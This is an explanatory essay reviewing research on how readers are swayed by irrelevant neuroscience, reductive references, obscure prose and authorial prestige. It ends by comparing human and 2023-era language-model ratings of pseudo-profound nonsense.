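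The effects varied widely around the average. Bennett and McLaughlin estimated that 87 percent of the variation among the results reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Their prediction interval, the range where the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall, ran from −0.22 to 0.72. Removing eight outliers lowered the average to 0.20 and narrowed the interval to between 0 and 0.40.

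Part of the variation comes from combining quite different tasks. In some experiments, mock jurors heard that a violent defendant had a brain abnormality. The abnormality may well be relevant to how responsible or dangerous the defendant is, so unlike the curse-of-knowledge item, these experiments don't test irrelevant content.

The effect was larger when the same people saw material with and without neuroscience (0.28) than when different people saw each (0.18). Comparing the two versions seems to make neuroscience more impressive, even though readers who see both might be expected to guess the purpose and correct for it. In an experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, a brain picture raised ratings by half a standard deviation among people who had just seen a version without one, but had no effect on people who saw the picture first.

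After looking at the data, Bennett and McLaughlin also noticed that the effect depended on what readers were asked to rate. Among experiments that gave each reader only one version, the effect averaged 0.28 for satisfaction, quality or self-reported understanding, but 0.09 for convincingness, which usually meant agreement with the main claim. They suggest that mentioning the brain changes how readers feel about a text more than it changes their considered view of its claims. In some of the experiments with the largest effects, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues had told readers that the findings were solid and only the explanations were in question, so readers did not need to be convinced of the findings.

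The problem with this comparison is that 11 of the 18 results on convincingness are the ones Michael and colleagues pooled in their study of brain pictures. The average might be low because pictures have little effect, or because the control article was already full of neuroscience, rather than because of the question readers answered. Rhodes and colleagues provide better evidence because they measured several outcomes in one study. Neuroscience did not make their article more convincing, but it modestly raised ratings of quality and raised self-reported understanding by 0.94 standard deviations. Readers became no better at spotting a flaw in the research. The distinction may well be real, but it needs more experiments of this kind.

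The 0.28 figure is probably more relevant to how people grade arguments, because a teacher marking an essay on free will is supposed to judge how good the argument is, whether or not it changed the teacher's mind. Both figures could be somewhat inflated. Few small experiments with null results had been published, and only one of the four unpublished studies that Bennett and McLaughlin found reported a significant effect.

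### Education and expertise

Since 2008, a course on scientific practice at the University of Göttingen has included the curse-of-knowledge item. Each of 887 biology and biochemistry students rated one of the four explanations from −2 to 2. Väth and colleagues report that adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the circular one's, which went from −0.04 to 0.07. Results varied widely from year to year, and the overall pattern became clear only after about 400 students, which is a reason for caution about the 2008 results from 22 students and 48 experts.

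Väth and colleagues then ran a preregistered online study, publishing their plan before they collected data. They hoped for 1,000 participants but got 430. Together, the participants rated explanations of all 18 findings from the original experiment, with each person rating up to four. The effect of the added neuroscience depended on the reader's expertise. The last column of this table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how a remark about the brain changed the odds of a higher rating. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, and a value below 1 means the remark lowered ratings.

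| Reader's education | Readers | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
| General university degree | 112 | × 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | × 0.6 |

Replacing a circular explanation with a good one also doubled the odds, so for readers with only a high school diploma, a remark about the brain had about as much effect as an actual explanation. The statistical model assumes that the effect changes steadily from one level to the next, and the figures for the smallest groups depend on that assumption. The scale also combines general education with knowledge of neuroscience, so the study doesn't show which of them protects people.

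The 2008 study found that neuroscience helped circular explanations more than good ones, but Väth and colleagues found no clear sign of this. If there is no such difference, that weakens the idea that readers use neuroscience to fill gaps in an explanation, because good explanations should have fewer gaps. However, the two experiments used somewhat different wording and designs, and 430 readers may be too few to detect a modest difference.

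Experts were also not clearly better than other readers at telling good explanations from circular ones, and some gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3 out of 3. Expertise seems to have stopped them from giving extra credit for neuroscience without much improving this more basic skill. It may not help people outside their own subject, since scientists from other fields still gave irrelevant neuroscience extra credit in the research that Bennett and McLaughlin reviewed.

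Some of the 18 findings got higher ratings than others regardless of the explanation that came with them, and this spread was about as large as the gap between good and circular explanations. When Weisberg and colleagues analyzed their four findings separately, neuroscience clearly raised ratings for two, made little difference to a third, and lowered ratings slightly, if at all, for the fourth. So an experiment that uses a single text, like the one in Göttingen, can easily produce an unrepresentative result.

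### References to a more basic science

The effect may extend beyond neuroscience. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, proposed that people like any explanation that refers to smaller parts or more fundamental processes. They ranked six sciences from top to bottom: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. For findings in each science, they wrote explanations with and without an irrelevant reference to the science one step down. Physics has no lower step, so there they referred to smaller particles or more fundamental forces.

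One of the biological findings was that male anole lizards bob their heads faster when another male is nearby. The good explanation is that males defend their territory in the mating season and bob their heads as a sign of aggression. The version with chemistry adds that aggression is associated with raised levels of testosterone and other hormones. That may be true, but it doesn't help explain why the lizard reacts to a rival.

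The 259 participants rated explanations that referred to a more basic science 1.26 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.04 for those that didn't. The effect was largest for psychological explanations with added neuroscience. It was only marginally significant in each of physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, and it reversed in social science, where a reference to psychology lowered ratings.

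It's hard to find one explanation that fits all of these results. Participants rated neuroscience as more rigorous, difficult and prestigious than biology, so if they were rewarding prestige, adding biology to a neuroscience explanation should have lowered its rating. Adding biology seems to have raised the rating slightly, which favors the idea that people like more basic sciences. But psychology is more basic than social science, and participants also rated it higher, so both ideas wrongly predict that adding psychology would raise the ratings of social science explanations. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people may dislike explanations at the level of persons.

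Some preference for information from the next more basic science is reasonable. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, asked 82 people which research methods would help answer questions in five sciences. The participants mostly chose methods from the same science or the next more basic one, and were especially likely to want neural data for questions about psychology. Expecting studies of the brain to help explain the mind is a sensible rule of thumb, but it is a mistake to give an explanation credit for mentioning the brain when the mention explains nothing.

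The evidence for a general preference was never strong. The 95% interval for the average effect ran from 0.02 to 0.42 points, so it barely excluded zero. Even if the true effect equaled the estimate, an identical experiment would reach statistical significance only a little over half the time.

Later attempts to replicate the effect have not gone well. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online catalog of replications, describes a failed attempt that Boyce and colleagues published in 2023 as part of a collection of student projects. This failure is weak evidence against the effect, because the study was unlikely to detect it. The study did not even find a significant preference for good explanations over bad ones, which Hopkins and colleagues had measured at 1.23 points, more than five times the effect of the irrelevant reference.

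The three preregistered experiments in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) are harder to dismiss. Their materials and procedures were similar to the originals, and in some cases identical, but none of them reproduced the effect. *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes on Credibility* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier presentation of this work, reports that it made no difference whether the topic was politically charged or whether participants were liberal or conservative. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the effect may be weaker than previously thought and is possibly changing over time.

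The effect may have shrunk over time, since readers have had years of headlines about the brain and may have grown tired of them. Bennett and McLaughlin looked for a trend in the neuroscience experiments and estimated that the effect had shrunk by 0.011 standard deviations a year. They treat this as minor, but over 15 years it adds up to about 0.17, or two-thirds of the average effect. The interval around this estimate is wide, running from a fall of about 0.5 over that period to a rise of 0.2. Replications also tend to produce smaller effects than the studies they repeat, which would create a downward trend even if readers had not changed.

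The clearest way to detect a change in readers is to give similar people the same text year after year. The classes in Göttingen come close to this, with data from 2008 to 2022 except for two pandemic years, and Väth and colleagues saw no systematic change. But the data cover only one item, which showed hardly any allure effect.

### How much a remark about the brain is worth

The effect of written neuroscience on lay readers has held up better than the effect of pictures or of other basic sciences. Its standardized effect on ratings of satisfaction or quality seems to be roughly 0.1 to 0.3. The lower end comes from the 2015 experiment that controlled for length, and the upper end comes from the meta-analysis, which probably overestimates the effect.

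The 2008 novices rated good explanations 1.16 points above circular ones on average, and explanations with neuroscience about 0.47 points above those without, so adding neuroscience raised ratings about 40 percent as much as giving a good explanation did. In the 2015 experiment with matched lengths, the differences were 0.71 and 0.23 points, so the neuroscience effect was about a third as large. An effect of this size matters most when two explanations are close in quality. In the side-by-side test, where only the circular explanation mentioned the brain, people still chose the good one slightly more than half the time.

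## Obscure prose and deference to its author

Readers of philosophy usually know who wrote what they are reading, unlike the people who rated explanations of the curse of knowledge, and this may affect how they judge a passage they can't follow. In *The Guru Effect*, the anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2010) tries to explain why readers of admired intellectuals so often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". He had often seen this in the Paris of Jean-Paul Sartre, Jacques Lacan and Jacques Derrida. By "guru" he means an intellectual master, not a religious one.

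### How trust turns obscurity into depth

*L'Effet-Gourou* (Sperber, 2009), a French version of the essay, starts from ordinary conversation. People expect a remark to be worth the effort of understanding it. If a clerk says that the train to Manchester leaves 22 minutes after 4:54, a traveler will wonder what happens at 4:54, since "5:16" would have been easier for both of them. In another example, which Sperber borrows from the philosopher Paul Grice, a critic writes that Miss X produced a series of sounds corresponding closely to the score of "Home Sweet Home". He could have written that she sang it, so readers conclude that she sang it badly. The roundabout wording takes more effort to understand, and readers look for extra meaning to account for that effort.

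How hard listeners look for meaning in a muddled statement depends on who is speaking. They lower their expectations and soon stop trying if the speaker has no particular standing, but if they trust the speaker, they take the extra difficulty as a sign of extra content.

This is often a good policy. In another of Sperber's examples, a teacher tells a girl called Lucy that cucumbers are 95 percent water. Lucy thinks of water as a liquid and cucumbers as solid, so she can't see how this could be true, but she accepts it and keeps thinking about it. Her parents also tell her that God is everywhere, and she accepts that in the same way. She will probably come to understand the claim about cucumbers, but nobody fully understands the one about God, as theologians know. Believers take the mystery as a sign of the doctrine's importance.

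A reader stuck on a page of Heidegger or Derrida doesn't know whether the thought was too deep to put simply or the author had no good reason to be obscure. Someone who already admires the author will hardly consider the second possibility.

The reader then tries out interpretations, also guided by trust in the author. Sperber compares this to a fortune-teller who sees a tall man, a bird, and loved ones suffering. The client is amazed, because the whole family fell ill after a holiday dinner and the man who sold them the turkey was very tall. The client made these connections but credits the fortune-teller with them. Similarly, a reader who has a good idea while puzzling over an obscure passage can easily credit the author with it.

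Sperber accepts using an author's reputation to interpret a difficult passage, but he worries that the favorable interpretation then becomes a reason to think even more highly of the author. Suppose a reader thinks that 90 percent of a philosopher's paragraphs contain something important, odds of 9 to 1. She meets one she can't follow, and she believes that empty paragraphs are three times as likely as important ones to be impossible to follow. Her odds for this paragraph should fall to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. She can still reasonably think it is probably important, but she should now think a little less of the philosopher. If she instead counts the paragraph as deep and trusts him more, she is using her trust as evidence for itself, and every further paragraph she can't follow will raise her trust again.

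A good argument should break this circle, but only for readers who can follow it. They will find a mathematical proof equally convincing when a known crook presents it. Sperber imagines Bob, whose teacher proves that there is no largest prime number. Bob doesn't understand the proof, but he accepts the result as proven because the teacher says so. A reader can accept a page of logical notation in a philosophy paper the same way.

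### From private admiration to public reputation

This process happens in a single reader's mind, although the initial trust often comes from other people. Sperber also describes how readers influence one another. Admirers recommend the books, teach them and write commentaries, and newcomers take this admiration as evidence of the books' merit. He argues that a whole population can then come to admire the books out of proportion to their merit.

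This could happen if newcomers count the same evidence several times. Suppose a newcomer gives a philosopher a 20 percent chance of being profound, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks an expert is twice as likely to admire a profound philosopher as an empty one. One admiring expert should double her odds to 2 to 4, or 33 percent. Five experts who each formed their own opinion should double them five times, to 32 to 4, or 89 percent. But if four of them admire the philosopher only because the fifth does, their admiration adds no evidence, and she should stay at 33 percent. She may be unable to tell whether the experts formed their opinions independently.

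Obscure prose probably makes experts on a text more likely to rely on each other's opinions, because it is hard to judge independently a text whose meaning nobody can establish. The experts can also tell any critic that he hasn't understood it.

Reputations can also grow unchecked without obscure prose. *Pseudoexpertise* (Fuhrer, Cova and colleagues, 2021) describes Stéphane Bourgoin, who was prominent in France for 30 years as an expert on serial killers. He wrote many books and regularly appeared in the national media. He later confessed to lying about his past, including his claims that he had trained with the FBI and interviewed 77 killers. True-crime books are not known for obscure prose, so the case suggests that public recognition can sustain itself with any style of writing.

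### Why readers don't give up

Sperber's reader could still lose patience, but readers of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan rarely do. Buekens and Boudry (2014) try to explain why in *The Dark Side of the Loon*. In normal conversation, understanding a claim is separate from accepting it. A listener can assume for a moment that a strange remark is true, work out what it would have to mean, and then decide whether to believe it. According to Buekens and Boudry, Lacan's readers are promised a deep insight that they will understand only once they have accepted what he says, so they have already accepted his claims by the time they interpret them.

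Lacan's readers largely supply the interpretation themselves. Buekens and Boudry compared interpretations of "the Other", one of his central terms, and found that it could stand for society, the law, the mother, the psychoanalyst, a person's own body or language. For the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, it could be the simulated reality in *The Matrix*. A term this loose will fit whatever a reader already believes about the mind, so the reader can find that belief in Lacan.

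Readers who have spent years working through an obscure author's prose find it painful to stop. Buekens and Boudry attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing 100 euros more than one enjoys gaining 100 euros, and to the sunk cost fallacy, which leads people to sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. G. A. Cohen noticed something similar in himself. As a young man he had struggled through the work of Louis Althusser and his fellow French Marxists. He later thought he had overrated the reasonable ideas he managed to extract from their texts, partly because he didn't want to have been wasting his time.

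In *The Dark Side of the Loon (1)*, a shorter account written for a blog, Boudry (2014) compares the search for meaning in obscure prose to the halting problem in computer science. Someone watching a program run may see it stop, but if it hasn't stopped yet, waiting longer can't prove that it never will. Similarly, a reader who doesn't yet understand Lacan can't rule out that another month of study might make everything clear.

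Some of Lacan's commentators also use his theory to excuse his prose. The theory holds that the unconscious is structured like a language and that speakers can never fully grasp meaning. These commentators say that his style imitates the unconscious, so any orderly summary would distort it. They take a critic's request for clarity as proof that he doesn't understand the theory. Buekens and Boudry call this an *epistemic defense mechanism*, a defense of a theory that draws on the theory itself. An outsider will find it circular, but it may convince someone who already accepts the theory.

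This is a case study of one author, chosen for his notoriety, and it contains no measurements. Buekens and Boudry point out that few interpreters of Lacan criticize him, and they attribute this to loss aversion. But people who think an author is worthless seldom spend years writing about him, so most of his interpreters would be admirers even without loss aversion. Some do change their minds, including Dylan Evans, whom Buekens and Boudry mention. He wrote a dictionary of Lacanian psychoanalysis and later an essay called "From Lacan to Darwin".

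### Can anyone clarify the text?

In *Deeper into Bullshit*, Cohen focuses on *unclarifiable* texts, where any apparent success in clarifying the text produces something no longer recognizable as what it said. He also gives a rough test for unclarity: a text fails if adding or removing a "not" makes it no more or less plausible. "Dahlia's believing is not the place where the ought arrives" sounds about as good without the "not", so a reader who finds either version plausible probably hasn't grasped a claim. "All of Dahlia's beliefs are true" passes the test easily because its negation is far more believable.

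The result depends on who takes the test. Someone who has never studied topology will find "every compact Hausdorff space is normal" just as plausible with a "not" in it, though it is a precise statement with a short proof. So the test needs competent readers, and the two sides disagree about who counts as a competent reader of Lacan. His followers may insist that they can tell the difference. An experimenter could give them passages they hadn't seen, with the meaning of a random half reversed, and ask which ones Lacan wrote. If they did no better than chance, they would find it hard to defend their claim to understand him.

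The social theorist Jon Elster uses the word *obscurantism* more broadly. Elster (2012), in *Hard and Soft Obscurantism in the Humanities and Social Sciences*, applies it to any school of thought that is predictably unlikely to produce anything of value. He finds the soft kind in literary theory, psychoanalysis and much French social thought. The hard kind consists of mathematical models and statistical analysis in the social sciences. Elster (2016), in *Tool-box or toy-box*, roughly defines hard obscurantism as models and procedures that have become "ends in themselves" and lost their connection to explanation.

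One of Elster's examples of soft obscurantism is Edward Said's reading of Jane Austen's *Mansfield Park*. Said suggests that Sir Thomas Bertram runs his plantations in Antigua the way he runs his house, and remarks that nothing in the novel contradicts this. Elster agrees, but adds that nothing in it supports the idea either. An example of hard obscurantism is a model that explains people's behavior by calculations that fill pages of a mathematical appendix and take years of professional training to learn. Elster asks how ordinary people could be making these calculations.

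A reader can understand both of these, so they aren't obscure in the way Lacan's prose is. Elster objects to how the method relates to what it is supposed to explain, which puts hard obscurantism close to what Romer calls mathiness. Elster suggests that people feel a mental "click" when they find the cause of something. They also feel a click when they notice an analogy or see that someone benefits, and they mistake this for the click of explanation.

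Deferring to work like this can do harm when people act on it. In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich concluded from national statistics that each execution in the United States saved eight lives. A year later the government's lawyer cited this to the Supreme Court, which upheld several death penalty laws, though the Court said it had not relied on the evidence. According to Elster, other researchers later discredited Ehrlich's work. Elster is much less careful when he criticizes whole disciplines than when he discusses individual examples, and he admits that his article may seem "long on assertions and short on arguments".

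### Do readers reward difficult prose?

If Sperber is right, difficult prose should tend to help an author readers trust and hurt one they don't. Two well-known papers measured the effect of difficulty and reached opposite conclusions.

J. Scott Armstrong's 1980 paper *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* started from the "Dr. Fox" lecture of the early 1970s, in which an actor with invented credentials gave a meaningless talk to professional educators and got good ratings. Armstrong first compared ten management journals and found that the more prestigious ones tended to be harder to read, with a correlation of 0.7. With only ten journals, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.13 to 0.92. The prestigious journals may also have been harder to read because they published more technical research.

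Armstrong's experiment is better evidence. He took four passages from management journals and varied how difficult they were to read while keeping the content the same. He then asked 32 faculty members to rate the competence of the research, without telling them the author or the journal. They rated the harder versions higher. Armstrong called the support for the hypothesis modest, which seems right for 32 readers and four passages.

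In the first experiment of Daniel Oppenheimer's 2006 paper *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, 71 Stanford undergraduates read application essays for graduate school. Some saw the original essays, and others saw versions in which Oppenheimer had replaced words with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which gave a score from −7 for a confident rejection to 7 for a confident acceptance. The original essays averaged 0.67, moderately altered ones −0.17, and heavily altered ones −2.1.

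Words taken from a thesaurus can be wrong as well as long, so the students may have been marking down bad English. To address this, Oppenheimer ran another experiment in which he replaced the long words in a wordy dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers thought the author of the simplified version was more intelligent.

Another of his experiments speaks directly to Sperber's prediction. Thirty-nine students read a paragraph from Descartes's *Meditations* in one of two published translations, one easier than the other. Oppenheimer told only half of them who the author was. They rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7, with these averages:

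| | Easier translation | Harder translation |
|---|---|---|
| Told that Descartes wrote it | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Not told the author | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The author's known prestige doesn't seem to explain why the two papers disagree. Armstrong's readers rewarded difficulty without knowing who the author was, while Oppenheimer's penalized it even when they knew the author was Descartes. The penalty was slightly larger with the famous name (0.9 points against 0.7), whereas Sperber's account suggests that fame should shrink or reverse it. But each group had only about ten students. If their ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the two penalties would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so fame could have substantially increased or reduced the penalty.

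The table also suggests a different reason why so many revered authors are hard to read. Descartes's name added 1.6 to 1.8 points, about twice as much as the easier translation did, so a hard translation with his name (5.6) still scored higher than an easy, anonymous one (4.7). If this holds more widely, established authors can write obscurely without losing their readers, but unknown authors can't. Most of the obscure authors still read would then be famous ones, even if nobody admired obscurity. Sperber's observations in Paris fit this explanation about as well as they fit his own.

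Armstrong and Oppenheimer may have reached different results because they asked different readers different questions. Armstrong asked academics to judge research in a field where technical prose is normal, and the academics may have assumed that the harder passages came from better journals. If so, they were trusting a type of publication rather than a person. Oppenheimer mostly asked students how intelligent an author was. His results agree better than Armstrong's with those of Cruz and Lombrozo, whose readers were less satisfied when jargon replaced ordinary words.

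In both papers the readers could probably work out what the texts meant, but Sperber is concerned with readers who can't. Oppenheimer's last experiment comes closest to the psychology Sperber describes. Some students got an essay from a printer that was low on toner, so they could see why it was hard to read. They overcorrected for the difficulty and judged the essay more favorably than students with a clean copy did. A follower of Lacan can likewise blame the difficulty on the nature of the unconscious rather than on the author, and may overcorrect in the same way. However, the toner experiment had only 27 participants, and faint print is a very different kind of difficulty from Lacan's prose.

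### The same nonsense from a physicist and a guru

Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of trust on a much larger scale in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, showing meaningless statements to 10,195 people in 24 countries. The statements came from a website that strings New Age buzzwords together, a kind of nonsense many other experiments have used. Each participant read two three-sentence statements, one supposedly from Edward K. Leal, an authority in particle physics, and the other from Saul J. Adrian, a spiritual authority. The team also swapped the two names, and varied which statement went with which speaker between participants.

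On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points more credible than the guru's (95% interval 0.60 to 0.79), a standardized effect of about 0.4. The scientist scored higher in all 24 countries, although Hoogeveen and colleagues had expected no overall difference. The gap was smaller among more religious people. When the team analyzed only the first statement each person saw, the gap was 0.83 points, so it doesn't depend on people comparing the two speakers.

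About 76 percent of participants rated the scientist's statement at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55 percent for the guru's. The median rating was exactly at the midpoint, which many people may have chosen because they couldn't judge the statement, so these percentages don't necessarily show widespread gullibility. The experiment also had no version without a speaker, so the 0.70-point difference could come from trust in the scientist, distrust of the guru, or both. Hoogeveen and colleagues found that the guru's credibility varied more between countries than the scientist's.

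The speakers differed in more than their profession. The guru wore robes, and his statement appeared against a purple galaxy. The scientist wore an old-fashioned suit, and his statement appeared on a chalkboard covered in physics equations. Given Eriksson's results, the equations may account for some of the 0.70 points.

The larger problem is that every statement was nonsense, so there were no clear statements for comparison. A trusted speaker makes most claims more credible, whether clear or obscure, so the result doesn't show that trust helps obscure statements in particular. Testing that would require clear and obscure statements from both trusted and untrusted speakers, to see whether the penalty for obscurity shrinks or reverses when people trust the speaker. Oppenheimer's experiment with Descartes had this design, but its 39 readers were far too few.

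Participants spent slightly longer on the scientist's statement, with a median of 28.3 seconds against 27.0. Sperber would expect readers to work harder to understand someone they trust. But the standardized effect was only about 0.06, and participants were no better at recognizing words from the scientist's statement afterwards.

### When deference makes sense

Some difficult texts are worth the effort. Though scornful of academic prose, The Wilson Quarterly's *Wittgenstein's Curse* makes this point about the social theorist Thorstein Veblen, whose theory of conspicuous consumption was important despite the tortured sentences that H. L. Mencken mocked. The theory also passes Cohen's test, because "People buy expensive things partly to show that they can afford them" is recognizably what Veblen meant, and its negation is a different and less plausible claim. Buekens and Boudry likewise distinguish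 difficulty from obscurity, citing the philosopher Donald Davidson as a difficult writer whom few would call obscure. Readers, however, have to decide whether to make the effort before they know whether an author is difficult or obscure.

Accepting what one doesn't understand can also be rational. Fuhrer and colleagues write that one role of experts is to save everyone else from having to become experts. Boudry points out that people accept *E* = *mc*² with little idea of what it means. He attributes the equation to general relativity, but it comes from special relativity. Hoogeveen and colleagues add that when people can't evaluate a claim themselves, it makes sense to rely on what they know about its source. Vaccination, for example, sounds like a bad idea until people learn who recommends it and why.

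It is safer to defer to an expert whose mistakes would be noticed than to one who is merely admired. Sperber trusts Dr. Z partly because her treatments have worked for him, and other mathematicians could catch a mistake by Bob's teacher. Someone who defers to a philosopher about free will has no comparable record of correct answers and is mostly relying on what other philosophers think of the author. Deference is safer on narrower questions, such as whether an argument is valid or which objections it has to meet, because other specialists can check the answers. Fuhrer and colleagues note that real experts also know which questions in their field are still open. A philosopher who says that free will is one of them deserves more trust than one who claims to have solved it in incomprehensible prose.

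A feeling of clarity can also mislead, so preferring clear writing doesn't solve the problem. C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that because nobody has time to investigate everything, people take the feeling that a matter is clear as a signal that they can stop. Real understanding makes it easier to classify things, see connections, produce explanations and pass them on. A manipulator can design a system of ideas that makes all of these feel easy, and has an advantage over honest thinkers because the ideas don't have to be accurate. Nguyen's two main examples are conspiracy theories, which can explain almost any event, and the standardized numerical measures that bureaucracies use in place of richer values.

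Buekens and Boudry observe that people who "understand" Lacan can apply his concepts to any film, artwork or political event. His texts may be impenetrable, but his followers learn a system that lets them explain anything, and its ease of use could feel a lot like insight.

Nguyen's argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but Oppenheimer's simplified dissertation abstract shows that an author can benefit from simpler prose alone, since it described the same research as the original.

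## Profound-sounding nonsense rated by people and by language models

Before Hoogeveen and colleagues credited nonsense to a physicist and a guru, psychologists had tested similar nonsense without naming a speaker. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, tested how profound people find sentences with no intended meaning. Other researchers later gave the same sentences to GPT-4 and several other language models, so the judgments of people and models can be compared directly.

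### Sentences without an author

Pennycook and colleagues took their sentences from two websites. One randomly combines words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, the bestselling author of *Quantum Healing*. The other does the same with a list of New Age vocabulary. Both produce grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena," that look as if a person wrote them to communicate something.

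Participants were told that the statements came from "relevant websites" and were asked to think about what each one might mean. They then rated how profound it was, from 1 (not at all) through 2 (somewhat), 3 (fairly) and 4 (definitely) to 5 (very profound). The right rating for a random string of words is 1, because any higher rating means that the statement is at least somewhat profound.

Four studies produced these average ratings:

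| Study | Participants | Random nonsense | Motivational quotations | Mundane statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 students | 2.6 | | |
| 2 | 187 online | 2.46 | | |
| 3 | 114 online | 2.72 (half of it real tweets) | 3.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 232 online | 2.29 | 3.13 | |

Only 18 percent of the students in Study 1 gave the nonsense an average rating below 2, and 27 percent rated it above 3. *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio*, which used the same ten sentences, found a similar average of 2.66.

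People rated motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", higher than the nonsense, but the size of the gap varied between studies. If the differences between each person's average ratings for the two kinds of text follow a bell curve, the published statistics imply that about 64 people in 100 rated the quotations higher in Study 3, and about 85 in 100 in Study 4. The choice of texts may explain part of this variation. Half of the "nonsense" in Study 3 consisted of Chopra's tweets, which were chosen for their vagueness but which he presumably intended to mean something. Participants in Study 2 had rated those tweets 0.3 points higher than the random sentences.

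### Generous readers and discerning readers

Some participants rated the nonsense much higher than others did. In Study 1, those who gave higher ratings tended to do worse on a vocabulary test (a correlation of −0.37) and on word problems with a tempting wrong answer (−0.33). They also tended to be more religious (0.27) and more likely to call statements like "A rock lives for a long time" literally true (0.31). Later studies found similar correlations with belief in the paranormal, and a weaker one with belief in conspiracy theories. None of these correlations is strong. Vocabulary, for instance, accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in ratings.

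*Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, by Sepúlveda‐Páez, Leiva‐Bianchi and colleagues, later combined the research in 12 meta-analyses. It too found that people receptive to such nonsense tended to have lower cognitive ability, more faith in intuition and stronger paranormal beliefs, according to Dolan's *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* (2025).

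Someone who rates nonsense highly may be unable to tell it from a meaningful quotation, or may just call most things profound. To separate these two possibilities, Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's rating of the nonsense from their rating of the meaningful quotations. In Study 3, people who were better at avoiding common reasoning errors tended to show a slightly larger gap (a correlation of 0.23). In Study 4 the correlation was 0.10, which chance could easily produce.

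There is better evidence that some people rate statements generously in general. People who rated the nonsense highly also tended to rate the quotations highly, with correlations of about 0.4 in both studies. In Study 3, 22 of the 114 participants found some profundity in mundane statements, such as the fact that newborn babies need constant attention. So people who give nonsense low ratings may do so partly because they are hard to impress.

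The experiment may also have encouraged generous ratings, because nobody warned participants that some sentences might be meaningless. Pennycook and colleagues point out that people may assume researchers show them statements that mean something, and may take vagueness as a sign of depth for the reasons Sperber gives.

### GPT-4 and other models of 2023

In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and five smaller models: Flan-T5 XL, Vicuna 13B, Tk-Instruct 11B, and Llama-2 13B both with and without RLHF. All of these are now several generations old. Each model rated 30 nonsense statements from Study 2, 10 mundane statements and 10 motivational quotations on the scale people had used. They ran each test 20 times because a model can give a different answer each time.

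The models ranked the three types of statement in the same order as people did, with mundane statements lowest and quotations highest. They also agreed somewhat with people about individual statements. After accounting for statement type and prompt wording, each additional point in a model's rating was associated with an average human rating 0.15 points higher.

But most of the models gave higher scores than people did. The nonsense averaged 3.70, apparently for GPT-4, since the main text gives detailed statistics only for that model, compared with 2.56 for people. That gap of 1.14 points is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of people's average ratings, which was roughly 0.8. It isn't comparable with the effect of adding neuroscience to an explanation, because that effect comes from changing the text rather than the judge.

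People and GPT-4 both overrated the nonsense, and GPT-4 did so more. Herrera-Berg and colleagues conclude that people saw through it while GPT-4 did not, because they count any average below 3 as "not profound". Pennycook and colleagues looked at nearly the same human average and concluded that people had largely failed to detect the nonsense. Their reading fits the wording of the scale better, because 2 means "somewhat profound".

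Models could have seen the published sentences during training, along with the verdict that they were meaningless. Herrera-Berg and colleagues therefore also tested 30 new sentences from the same sources and 30 made by swapping words in the originals, and found no difference in the ratings. One word-swapped example, "Forgiveness means letting go of the hope for a better past", is meaningful, although the set was supposed to be nonsense. This doesn't affect the 3.70, because they left both new sets out of the main analysis.

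That problem extends beyond this experiment. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) examined collections of deviant sentences used in research on meaning, and found that many made sense even without context and few were pure nonsense. A judge that gives such a sentence a 2 may have found a meaning that the experimenter missed.

### Correct order and inflated scores

A judge can put texts in the right order and still score nonsense too highly. Whether this does any harm depends on which texts get the extra points. Here are three imaginary judges using the same five-point scale:

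| | Mundane statement | Nonsense | Good aphorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Judge A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Judge C | 1 | 3.9 | 4 |

All three judges rank the nonsense above the mundane statement and below the aphorism. Judge B gives every text one point more than Judge A, so anyone who knows this can subtract a point to get A's scores. The extra point doesn't change which of two texts an editor using B would choose, but an editor who accepts everything B rates 3 or higher will publish the nonsense.

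Judge C scores the other two texts correctly, but is much worse at choosing between the nonsense and the aphorism. Suppose each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Judges A and B would prefer the nonsense in about 0.2% of comparisons, and C would prefer it in about 44%. Subtracting a constant from all of C's scores wouldn't change this.

GPT-4 looked more like Judge B. It overrated all three types of statement. Herrera-Berg and colleagues found no sign that it favored nonsense in particular, although a test on 50 statements could miss a modest preference. The smaller models erred like Judge C, but less severely. Flan-T5 and Vicuna overrated only the nonsense, and both versions of Llama-2 overrated the nonsense most.

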